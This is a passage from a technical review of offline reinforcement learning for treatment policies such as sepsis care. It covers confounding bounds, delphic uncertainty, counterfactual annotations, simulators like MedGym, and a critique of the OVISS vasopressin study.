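If the memoryless assumption holds, the recorded state predicts the next state as well as the full recorded history does. Researchers can check this and reject the assumption if the check fails, but clinicians may still have had lasting private knowledge even if it passes.

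*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) also assumes that hidden causes are short-lived, but it sets no limit on their strength and so needs no Λ. At each step, it uses the recorded transitions for the share of patients who got the action and allows any possible next state for the rest. It then works backwards to a lowest and a highest value, and proves that no narrower interval is justified under its assumptions.

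Such intervals widen quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose clinicians agree with the evaluated policy half the time, and a patient who is treated differently might have died or recovered under the policy. The interval for survival is 50 percentage points wide after one decision, 75 after two and 97 after five. With 90% agreement, it is 41 points wide after five decisions and 85 after 18. Alvarez and Ferrando's method is therefore most useful when there are few decisions and clinicians already do mostly what the policy recommends.

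The error is harder to bound when unrecorded causes persist over time. Alvarez and Ferrando describe an extension of the marginal sensitivity model that Tan published in 2025. The extension allows such causes but requires a limit on their strength in every period.

### Penalising disagreement between models

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, by Pace and colleagues, takes a less formal approach that works with many variables and steps. They train several models of the data, each with its own invented hidden variable that affects both treatment and outcome. Each model, which they call a *compatible world*, must reproduce the recorded treatments and outcomes. The worlds can still give different estimates of what another policy would achieve.

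The drug example has at least three such worlds. In the first, all patients are equally ill and the drug raises mortality. In the second, the drug does nothing and clinicians treat 60% of the patients at risk. In the third, the drug helps and clinicians treat 80% of the severely ill. All three produce the same records, but if everyone got the drug, mortality would be 42% in the first, 35% in the second and 30% in the third.

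Pace and colleagues use the variance of the estimated value across worlds as a measure of uncertainty about hidden causes, which they call *delphic uncertainty*. They subtract it from the target in conservative Q-learning (CQL):

new target = old target − λ · Var_w[ Q_w(s, a) ]

where w runs over the worlds and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers first tested this on a version of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. The simulated clinicians knew whether a patient had diabetes, but the records omitted it. Delphic uncertainty rose as clinicians relied more on the hidden diagnosis, and did not fall with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects depended on diabetes in this experiment, so the method correctly penalized them most. Policies learned with the penalty did better in the simulator than those from plain CQL, batch-constrained Q-learning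 (BCQ) or imitation of the clinicians, especially when clinicians relied heavily on the diagnosis.

They then trained policies on records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays, with a reward for avoiding circulatory failure. To create known hidden causes, they deleted variables such as age and weight before training and used them again only to evaluate the policies. The table shows some of the estimated values, where higher is better. Strength is the largest factor by which the deleted variables changed the probability of a treatment.

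| Deleted variables | Strength | BCQ | Imitation | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 | about 200 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when the deleted variables mattered a great deal to clinicians and made no clear difference otherwise. It recovered only part of the lost score, since CQL scored 68.2 with nothing deleted. BCQ, which keeps only common actions, scored lowest in every row, below plain imitation.

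The evaluation adjusts for the deleted variables but not for anything the hospital never recorded, so the scores may still be biased. Six clinicians compared treatments without knowing which method had produced them, and they also favoured the new policy over CQL's, though their judgement has limits too.

Delphic uncertainty is also not a bound, because a handful of trained models covers few of the worlds that fit the data, and models with similar designs may agree only because of their design. A penalty based on the models' disagreement may fail to change a wrong recommendation. In the drug example with Λ = 4, the ranges for giving and withholding the drug are both 37.5 points wide, so the penalty could lower both estimates by the same amount and still rank "no drug" higher.

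### Choosing Λ

Researchers can't determine Λ from the records, so they have to choose it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a common approach, comparing it with recorded variables. If smoking changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, a researcher who doubts that any hidden cause has twice the explanatory power of smoking might set Λ to 3. This arithmetic is debatable because odds ratios multiply, so two separate causes as strong as smoking would give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 rather than 3.

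The intensive care study suggests that such comparisons can also produce very large values. Deleting age alone gave a strength of 48, and deleting surgical status gave 3.2. These figures are ratios of probabilities rather than odds, and each is the most extreme ratio found, so a few poorly estimated probabilities could inflate them. They are still a reason not to assume that Λ is close to 1. If a bedside impression matters to clinicians as much as age does, the interval will be almost as wide as one with no assumptions.

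Researchers can also ask clinicians questions that help them choose Λ. Suppose doctors treat 10% of patients with a given chart, and say they would treat half of the patients with that chart who looked worst at the bedside. The odds of treatment rise from 1/9 to 1, so Λ is at least 9. Most people find it easier to answer a question about ten patients with the same chart than to choose an odds ratio, although doctors may misjudge what they would do.

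A trial can rule out values of Λ that are too small. If a trial in similar patients found 30% mortality with the drug and 40% without, the smallest Λ whose ranges contain both results would be 2.33. This is only a minimum, and the true value in the example is 4. Using that minimum for a different drug would be risky, because doctors may rely on other unrecorded information when they prescribe it.

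A single limit on the influence of unrecorded causes may not suit every dose. Clinicians might follow a routine for small doses of a vasopressor but rely heavily on bedside judgement before giving a very large one. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes sensitivity models for treatments measured on a continuous scale, including one by Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) in which the limit varies with the dose.

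Reporting how the conclusion changes as Λ rises is often more useful than defending one value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such reporting as the purpose of sensitivity methods. For the drug example, a researcher could write that withholding the drug looks better only if hidden information changes the odds of treatment by less than a factor of 1.5. Most clinicians would immediately recognize this as a weak result.

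### Instruments and proxy variables

With the right extra variable, researchers can replace the interval with a single estimate.

An *instrument* is a variable that changes which treatment patients get, has no other effect on their outcomes, and shares no hidden causes with those outcomes. Suppose that the drug in the example was in short supply in half of the weeks. Clinicians treated 30% of patients in those weeks and 70% in the others, and mortality was 37% and 33%. The effect of the drug is then

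(33% − 37%) / (70% − 30%) = −0.1

or 10 deaths prevented per 100 patients treated, which is correct. We did not need to know who was severely ill, because patients who arrived during a shortage were no sicker than the others.

Dividing by the 40-point change in treatment magnifies any error from a wrong assumption, though. If the supply problem also delayed antibiotics and this raised mortality in those weeks by two points, the estimated benefit would be 15 deaths prevented per 100 patients instead of 10. If the drug's effect varies between patients, the estimate describes only those whose treatment depended on the supply, and only if a shortage never made anyone more likely to get the drug. A course of treatment with several decisions needs an instrument that affects each of them.

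*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines an instrument with a limit on hidden causes to derive intervals for the average effect.

A *proxy variable* is a recorded trace of the hidden cause. Suppose nurses put 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones in beds near their station, and that the choice of bed has nothing else to do with treatment or survival. Of the 500 treated patients, 310 were near the station and 143 of them died, while 67 of the other 190 died. From the nurses' habits, we can work out that the group near the station contained 280 severely ill patients and 30 mildly ill ones, and that the other group contained 120 and 70. Two equations then give the two unknown death rates:

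280 × (severe rate) + 30 × (mild rate) = 143

120 × (severe rate) + 70 × (mild rate) = 67

The solution is 50% and 10%. Since half of all patients were severely ill, mortality with the drug for everyone would be 30%.

This required us to know how nurses assigned beds. If researchers wrongly believed the figures were 80% and 20%, the same calculation would give 38% mortality with the drug and 32% without it, and the drug would look harmful again.

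*Proximal causal inference* avoids needing these figures by using further proxies, or earlier and later measurements of the same patient. It requires *completeness*, which roughly means that the proxies vary with every aspect of the hidden cause that matters. Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that nobody can verify this from the data, and that the equations are hard to solve reliably. For example, if nurses put 52% of the severely ill and 48% of the mildly ill near the station, a few more or fewer patients in one group could completely change the answer.

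### Why harm to individuals is harder to measure

All of these methods estimate averages, and a treatment that helps on average can still kill some patients. In the drug example, 60% of severely ill patients die without the drug and 50% die with it. We can't tell from these figures how many of these patients the drug kills.

If 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it, the treatment might save 10% and harm nobody. Or it might save 50% and kill 40% who would have survived without it. If whether a patient would survive with treatment were independent of whether they would survive without it, the treatment would kill 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% and save 30%. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these three cases, because the survival rates are the same in each and no patient is both treated and untreated.

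Researchers who want to say what would have happened to a particular patient must therefore assume how the two outcomes are related. In the 2019 paper that introduced their simulator, Oberst and Sontag assumed that an alternative treatment can change a patient's outcome only if it multiplies the probability of the new outcome by a larger factor than the probability of the original one. When the only outcomes are survival and death, this means that a drug that lowers average mortality in a group never kills anyone in that group who would have survived without it. That may be reasonable for some drugs, but a blood thinner can prevent many strokes and still cause a few fatal bleeds.

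*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines the *harm rate* of an action as the share of patients in a given state who would do worse with it than with a chosen reference action. The algorithm subtracts β times this rate from the reward, so a larger β makes the policy more cautious.

To calculate the rate, they use a *copula*, a formula that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. With normally distributed outcomes, it gives

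harm rate = Φ( (r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′) )

Here r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the action, r′ and σ′ are those for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation ρ between a patient's two outcomes can't be estimated from any data. Suppose an action improves the average outcome by 1 point over the reference action, and outcomes under each have a standard deviation of 2. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1.

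Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several values of ρ. They did this for four drug combinations, using 60 months of records from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with β = 3, ρ = 0 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with β = 3, ρ = 1 | 5.701 | 0.130 |
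| Learned with β = 7, ρ = 0 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Learned with β = 7, ρ = 1 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

The penalty cut the estimated harm rate by half or more, but reduced the outcome by 6% to 19% across all the settings tested. Recorded treatment had the highest harm rate, above even that of random treatment (0.339), so imitating it would not have been safe by this measure.

The results are weaker evidence about ρ than they seem. Li and colleagues report a harm rate for recorded treatment that is the same whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1, and the same is true of their rate for the policy without a penalty. Their formula should give different rates for different values of ρ, so they may have calculated these rates with only one value.

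The harm rate also depends on the choice of reference treatment. A policy that always gave the reference treatment would have a harm rate of zero by definition, even if that treatment were bad. The method also assumes no hidden causes of both treatment and outcome. Without that assumption, even the averages r and r′ are uncertain, and researchers would have to vary both Λ and ρ.

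## Evidence from outside the records

Bounds show how much uncertainty the records leave. To narrow the bounds, researchers need information that the records lack. They can ask clinicians how patients would have fared on other treatments, test policies on simulated patients, or run trials. Clinicians' predictions and simulators can both reintroduce the assumption that unusual treatments are dangerous.

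### Asking about treatments that patients did not get

A *counterfactual annotation* is an expert's prediction of how a patient in the records would have fared under a treatment the patient did not get. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows how to use such predictions in importance sampling.

Treating each annotation as an extra patient gives the wrong answer. Suppose the records contain two patients who both got drug A. One was mildly ill and survived, and the other was severely ill and died. An expert says the mildly ill patient would also have survived on drug B, and nobody annotates the severely ill patient. Counting the annotation as a third patient raises the apparent survival rate from one in two to two in three, because the mildly ill patient is counted twice.

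Tang and Wiens instead split each patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the annotations, so that every patient still counts once. If experts annotate every action the patient did not get, and all actions get equal weight, the estimate for a single decision is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) rᵢ + Σ_{a ≠ aᵢ} π(a | sᵢ) gᵢ(a) ]

Here rᵢ is patient i's recorded outcome and gᵢ(a) is the annotation for action a. In the earlier example of 200 patients in one state, 78 got a low dose and 60 of them survived. To evaluate a low dose for everyone, the formula uses the recorded outcomes of those 78 and the annotations for the other 122. If the experts correctly predict that 77% of the 122 would survive, the estimate is 77%. If they predict 60%, the estimate is 67%.

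The estimate includes 61% of the experts' error, because 61% of the patients did not get the low dose. An estimate for the high dose, which only 1% got, would include 99%. Annotations therefore influence estimates most for rare treatments, which clinicians have the least experience with.

When treatment has several steps, the expert has the harder task of predicting the patient's total future reward if clinicians took the other action now and then followed the evaluated policy. Clinicians would find it easier to predict what would happen if usual care followed. Tang and Wiens suggest correcting for the difference between the two predictions with a model of the disease built from the records, although any confounding in the records would affect the correction.

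They tested these versions on 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each from a sepsis simulator. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which measures how far the estimates typically were from the true values.

| Method | Error | Rank correlation with true values | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 77 |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 207 |
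| Split weights, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 0.995 | 994 |
| Split weights, annotations assume usual care | 0.070 | 0.96 | 994 |
| The same, with correction | 0.028 | 0.98 | 994 |

Ideal annotations cut the error by almost 90% and annotations made by assuming usual care cut it by only 38%, but the effective sample size was 994 in both cases. With complete annotations and equal weights, each patient's total weight for a decision is 1 whether the annotations are right or wrong, so a high effective sample size is not evidence that the annotations are good.

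The simulator supplied the annotations in this experiment, so no clinician took part. With 25 possible actions and 14 steps per patient, fully annotating 1,000 patients would take 336,000 judgements. Tang and Wiens propose collecting some of them and training a model to predict the rest.

### When the annotations are wrong

In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to limit the damage from bad annotations. They started from the doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted recorded outcomes. Annotations can help train the model, form part of the correction, or both.

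The first option, using the annotations only to train the model, is the safest because the recorded outcomes can then correct the model's errors, including those it learned from the annotations. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is right on average even if the annotations are biased. If the annotations are used in the correction, their bias carries over into the estimate, which can be worse than one that uses no annotations.

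But the proof holds only if the weights are correct and the records contain every action the policy uses. Suppose, as before, that a policy gives 30% of patients a drug that appears nowhere in the records, and that 80% of the others survive. If 90% would survive on the drug but experts predict 40%, overall survival would be 83% and the estimate would be 68%. No patient in the records got the drug, so researchers have no outcomes with which to correct the prediction. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend beyond treatments with some data, although researchers most need annotations for treatments with none.

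In simulations with a single decision, biased annotations did much more harm than noisy ones. Averaging over many annotators reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share.

Mandyam and colleagues also used MIMIC-IV records of patients who had received intravenous potassium. They tried to use the records of patients without kidney disease to estimate how well the doses used for patients with kidney disease worked. The reward depended on whether blood potassium was in the normal range two hours later. The annotations were predictions by OpenAI's language model o1 of a patient's potassium level after a different dose.

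With 100 annotations, the version that used them only to train the model had the smallest error of all the methods. Importance sampling with annotations had the largest, which Mandyam and colleagues take as a sign that o1's predictions were imperfect. The first result is encouraging, but a potassium level two hours after a dose is probably much easier to predict than survival after three days of treatment for sepsis. The comparison may also be inaccurate, because patients with kidney disease differ from other patients in more than their doses.

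More seriously, annotators may share the beliefs that kept a treatment out of the records. Suppose that in 1990, 2% of patients with heart failure took a beta-blocker, and cardiologists predicted 30% mortality if the other 98% took it. In CIBIS-II, 11.8% of patients died on the drug and 17.3% on placebo. Using the trial's figure for the treated patients, the equal-weight formula would put mortality on the drug at 0.02 × 11.8% + 0.98 × 30% = 29.6%. The drug would appear to cause 12 deaths per 100 patients, when in the trial it prevented about five.

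A frequency filter would also have excluded the drug, but without producing a death rate that looks like evidence. A language model trained on the medical literature of 1990 would probably have made the same mistake as the cardiologists.

Researchers can partly check annotators by asking them to predict outcomes that the records do contain, without showing them the results. If cardiologists predict 30% mortality for patients on a beta-blocker and far fewer died, either the predictions or the choice of patients is flawed. This check works only for treatments that at least some patients received.

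### Simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can give the same patient two different treatments and compare the results. But most people who build simulators start from the same kind of records.

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built 770 simulated sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each is a neural network fitted to one real patient's record and guided by simplified physiological equations. Each has six measurements, including oxygen, urine output and lactate. A policy controls the patient's oxygen, vasopressors and fluids for 96 hours.

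Wang and colleagues used MedGym to compare three offline methods: plain Q-learning with a neural network (DQN), conservative Q-learning (CQL), and CQL with a guardian that penalises actions far from the data. The methods learned from recordings of policies trained in the simulator, not from clinicians' records. For each simulated patient, the researchers trained a policy by trial and error, with a penalty for unsafe measurements, and then recorded what it did.

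The table shows results for ten test patients. "Own data" means the method learned from recordings of the same simulated patient, and "pooled data" means it learned from 100 others. A lower SOFA score means less organ failure.

| Method | Final SOFA, own data | Final SOFA, pooled data | Time with safe lactate, own data | Time with safe lactate, pooled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 7.81 | 9.34 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
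| CQL | 6.55 | 6.98 | 99.0% | 84.1% |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.06 | 99.9% | 89.6% |
| Policy that produced the data | 5.16 | – | 100% | – |

The pooled columns are closer to clinical use, since no hospital has a simulator of a patient who has just arrived. In those columns, CQL clearly beat DQN on the final SOFA score, and the guardian made almost no difference to that score. In a second experiment with 15 test patients, the pooled scores were 9.77 for DQN, 9.08 for CQL and 8.87 for guarded CQL, so caution helped less than in the first experiment.

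These results support the no-evidence claim, since DQN strayed furthest from the data and usually did worst, but they can't show that staying close to clinicians is safe. The policy that generated the data was trained in the same simulator Wang and colleagues later used to test the offline methods, and it had learned to avoid unsafe measurements there, so the "observed practice" was good by construction. If the recorded policy had been harmful, as large ventilator breaths were, a method that stayed close to it would have been harmful too.

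The guardian in this experiment is also cruder than the density estimate that Yan and colleagues used. It finds the centre of the recorded state-action pairs and penalises any pair more than half as far from it as the most distant recorded pair. Suppose half of a group of similar patients got no drug and the other half got a high dose. The centre would be a medium dose that nobody received, so the guardian would accept that dose and penalise both recorded treatments.

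A simulator can also reward the wrong treatment. In MedGym's sepsis version, the SOFA score counts the vasopressor dose itself as a sign of organ failure, and the reward includes a further penalty for using the drug. A policy can therefore increase its reward immediately by withholding vasopressors. Because the six simulated measurements do not include blood pressure, any resulting harm can appear only indirectly, for example through lactate or urine output.

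In one of the guiding equations, fluids raise the oxygen level in the blood if the coefficient is positive. But too much fluid can fill the lungs and lower the oxygen level. The neural network can learn to correct the equation, but only from what happened to that patient at the doses they received.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each real patient had only one course of treatment, so a close match between the simulator and the record does not show that the simulator responds correctly to other treatments. They add that testing it on another set of hospital records would not solve this, and they describe MedGym as a tool for comparing algorithms. It is useful for that because an algorithm that fails even in a simplified world with no hidden causes is unlikely to do well in a hospital.

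### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor in septic shock. If blood pressure stays low, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that also tightens blood vessels, but there is little evidence on when to start it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time, and is one of the largest studies of its kind.

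A rule learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals was tested on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. All the patients were already on norepinephrine. Each hour, the rule recommended either starting vasopressin or waiting, based on measurements such as blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. The table compares the rule with what clinicians did in the 227 hospitals. The last four rows give medians at the time vasopressin started.

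| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The learned rule would mainly change practice by giving vasopressin to far more patients. Starting vasopressin is a common decision, so a filter would allow it, but the rule as a whole differs greatly from practice. Of the 8,884 patients the rule would have treated, clinicians gave vasopressin to 2,362, and only 338 got it in the hour the rule chose (14% of the 2,362 and under 4% of the 8,884).

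Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours in which the clinician's decision matched the rule with hours in which it did not, using inverse probability weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

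This is a better test than a U-shaped plot of doses because it adjusts for how patients changed from hour to hour and uses deaths as the outcome. The result was similar across the outside databases. But the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and both could affect treatment and survival.

### How robust is the OVISS result?

The study's E-value is 1.46, so a hidden cause with a risk ratio of 1.46 with both agreement and death could explain the whole association. A weaker one, with risk ratios of about 1.27, could make the association statistically uncertain. Severity could easily have an effect of that size. The 1.27 is calculated from the upper end of the interval, 0.91, by treating the square root of the odds ratio as a risk ratio, a method that also reproduces the published 1.46.

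The rule could appear beneficial if the patients whose doctors agreed with the rule were healthier in ways the charts omit. Kalimouttou and colleagues mistakenly write that the hidden cause would have to make both agreement with the rule and death more likely. Such a cause would make the rule look worse than it is.

They also ran two checks that should show no effect if the method is sound. One tested whether agreement was related to dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and found no relation. But confounding by severity raises the risk of death in both odd and even hours, so this check would probably miss it.

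In the other check, a rule that always starts vasopressin two hours after shock begins showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is harder to reconcile with the main result than Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest. The learned rule also treats most patients, typically after four hours, so if it saves lives and the simpler rule does not, which patients get vasopressin and when must matter a great deal.

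The finding also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or when all parts of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1 (no effect). The two-hour result is hard to interpret because longer time steps can produce worse policies, as the diabetes simulation showed.

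The reward is easier to criticise because it can score a death as highly as a survival. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, a patient earned one point for each hour alive and lost 20 points for dying, with smaller bonuses for improvements such as lower lactate. Ignoring the bonuses, a patient who left intensive care in good condition after 24 hours would score 24, and so would one who died there after 44 hours. The Bottom Line also criticises the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, because it can select actions that clinicians never took in a given state, without penalty.

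### What earlier trials of vasopressin tested

Two randomised trials, VASST and VANISH, had already compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in septic shock. The Bottom Line reports that earlier trials found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. In OVISS, by contrast, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.46 to 0.49). Because vasopressin had little effect on the kidneys in trials, an association this strong suggests that some confounding remains.

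The trials don't refute the OVISS rule, because they compared two drugs and the rule is about when to add one to the other. Vasopressin could have no effect on average and still help patients who get it at the right moment. Kalimouttou and colleagues point to a hint in VASST that it worked better in less severe shock, but the test for a difference between the severity groups had a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence.

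The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor raises the same difficulty. Trials of early fluids have been inconclusive, so they neither support nor contradict it. Even if trials clearly favored restricting fluids, that would not validate the AI Clinician, because it chooses doses patient by patient and could restrict fluids on average while still recommending them for the wrong patients.

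A trial of the OVISS rule would randomly assign patients to care guided by the rule or to usual care. About 41% of patients in the outside hospitals died. If the odds ratio of 0.81 were causal and applied in full every hour, about 34% would die under the rule. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1,900 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the real difference were half as large, because clinicians often ignored the advice or already agreed with it, the trial would need about four times as many.

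### From a learned policy to a tested one

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six successive stages. Each stage depends on the earlier ones and does not replace them.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and rewards fit the medical decision? | Review by clinicians and others affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
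| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several evaluation methods, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other rewards, patient groups, hospitals and hidden causes |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Silent trials, randomised trials, controlled introduction |
| Lifecycle monitoring | Does the benefit last? | Tracking of outcomes, overrides and changes in the data |

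Forbidding or penalising rare actions helps at the third stage because it reduces extrapolation. Zhao describes this caution as evidence about an algorithm's statistical behaviour, "not a certificate of clinical safety". Annotations and simulators can improve estimates and help with stress tests, but neither shows what happens to patients when a hospital uses the policy.

OVISS reached the fourth stage, and its stress tests showed that equal weights removed the apparent benefit. Zhao argues that if small changes to the reward lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem with the reward and have not yet found the best policy. By that standard, the reward in OVISS needs more work before a trial.

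In a *silent trial*, the system makes recommendations for current patients but does not show them to clinicians. This can reveal practical failures that don't show up in old records. For example, the database may list a lactate result under the time the blood was drawn, even though the result reached the computer an hour later. A policy that seemed to react at once in the old records would then be late in practice. Researchers can also ask clinicians to review surprising recommendations before anyone acts on them. But a silent trial can't show whether the recommendations help patients, because the outcomes still come from the clinicians' own decisions, with the same confounding as in the old records.

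Once clinicians can see the advice, they may accept, change, delay or ignore it. Zhao therefore treats the clinician and the computer as a joint policy, and recommends recording how the system presents its advice and when clinicians override it. Even a safe algorithm can do harm if busy staff accept a recommendation based on a faulty measurement. Attentive experts may catch a poor algorithm's mistakes before they do much harm, so a trial with such experts may not predict the system's effects elsewhere.

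Monitoring has to continue after the policy is deployed, because the policy changes the data. If most patients in a hospital start vasopressin after four hours, the hospital's new records will contain few patients who started later or never. A researcher who retrained the policy on those records would have less evidence than before about whether early vasopressin helps, and a frequency filter might then exclude waiting.

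### Randomising between acceptable treatments

A hospital can also create the variation in treatment that its records lack. When a clinician considers two treatments equally good for a patient, a computer can assign one at random, with the consent and ethical approval that research requires.

In the earlier example of a drug that helps everyone, clinicians gave it mostly to severely ill patients, so it looked harmful in the records. Suppose that for 400 of the 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, the clinicians had no preference and chose by coin toss. On average, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients would get the drug, and 60 of these 200 would die (30%). Of the 200 who did not get it, 80 would die (40%). The comparison gives the right answer even though nobody recorded severity, because the coin toss does not depend on how ill a patient is.

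Randomisation also solves two problems with importance weights. Researchers know the probability of each treatment, so they don't have to estimate it, and it is close to zero only if they set it that way. However, the result applies only to patients for whom the clinicians had no preference. The records of the other 600 patients are as misleading as before.

A trial need not give patients a 50% chance of getting the less familiar treatment. An evenly split trial needs about 700 patients, about 350 of them on that treatment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 30%. If only 5% get the treatment, the trial needs about 3,500 patients, of whom 175 get it. This exposes fewer people to an uncertain treatment, but the trial takes much longer.

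A learning algorithm can fail to use this evidence. As with the small ventilator breaths, BCQ would bar a drug that only 5% of patients got, even if the 175 treated patients had clearly done better in a randomised comparison. Researchers who randomise a small share of treatments therefore need a method, such as SPIBB, that takes account of the amount of evidence instead of how common the treatment is.

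When a decision recurs often, researchers can randomise it each time, in a *micro-randomised trial*. HeartSteps, a series of studies of activity suggestions sent to people's phones, helped to establish this design. A trial with 100 people and five decisions a day for six weeks would include 21,000 randomisations. The design works well when each decision carries little risk and its effect appears quickly, for example as steps walked in the next hour. Zhao warns that the short-term response may not lead to better health, and that rapid randomisation could be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

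Randomising every step is also an inefficient way to test a whole course of treatment. With two options at each of 18 steps, only one patient in 131,072 would get the same option throughout. It is better to randomise each patient once, at the start, and have clinicians follow the assigned policy from then on, so that every patient provides evidence about a full course.

None of these designs would have worked for testing beta-blockers in heart failure in 1975, because few cardiologists considered the drugs an acceptable option. Testing a treatment that clinicians fear requires a trial designed around the suspected harm. The beta-blocker trials did this by enrolling stable patients and starting them on small doses.
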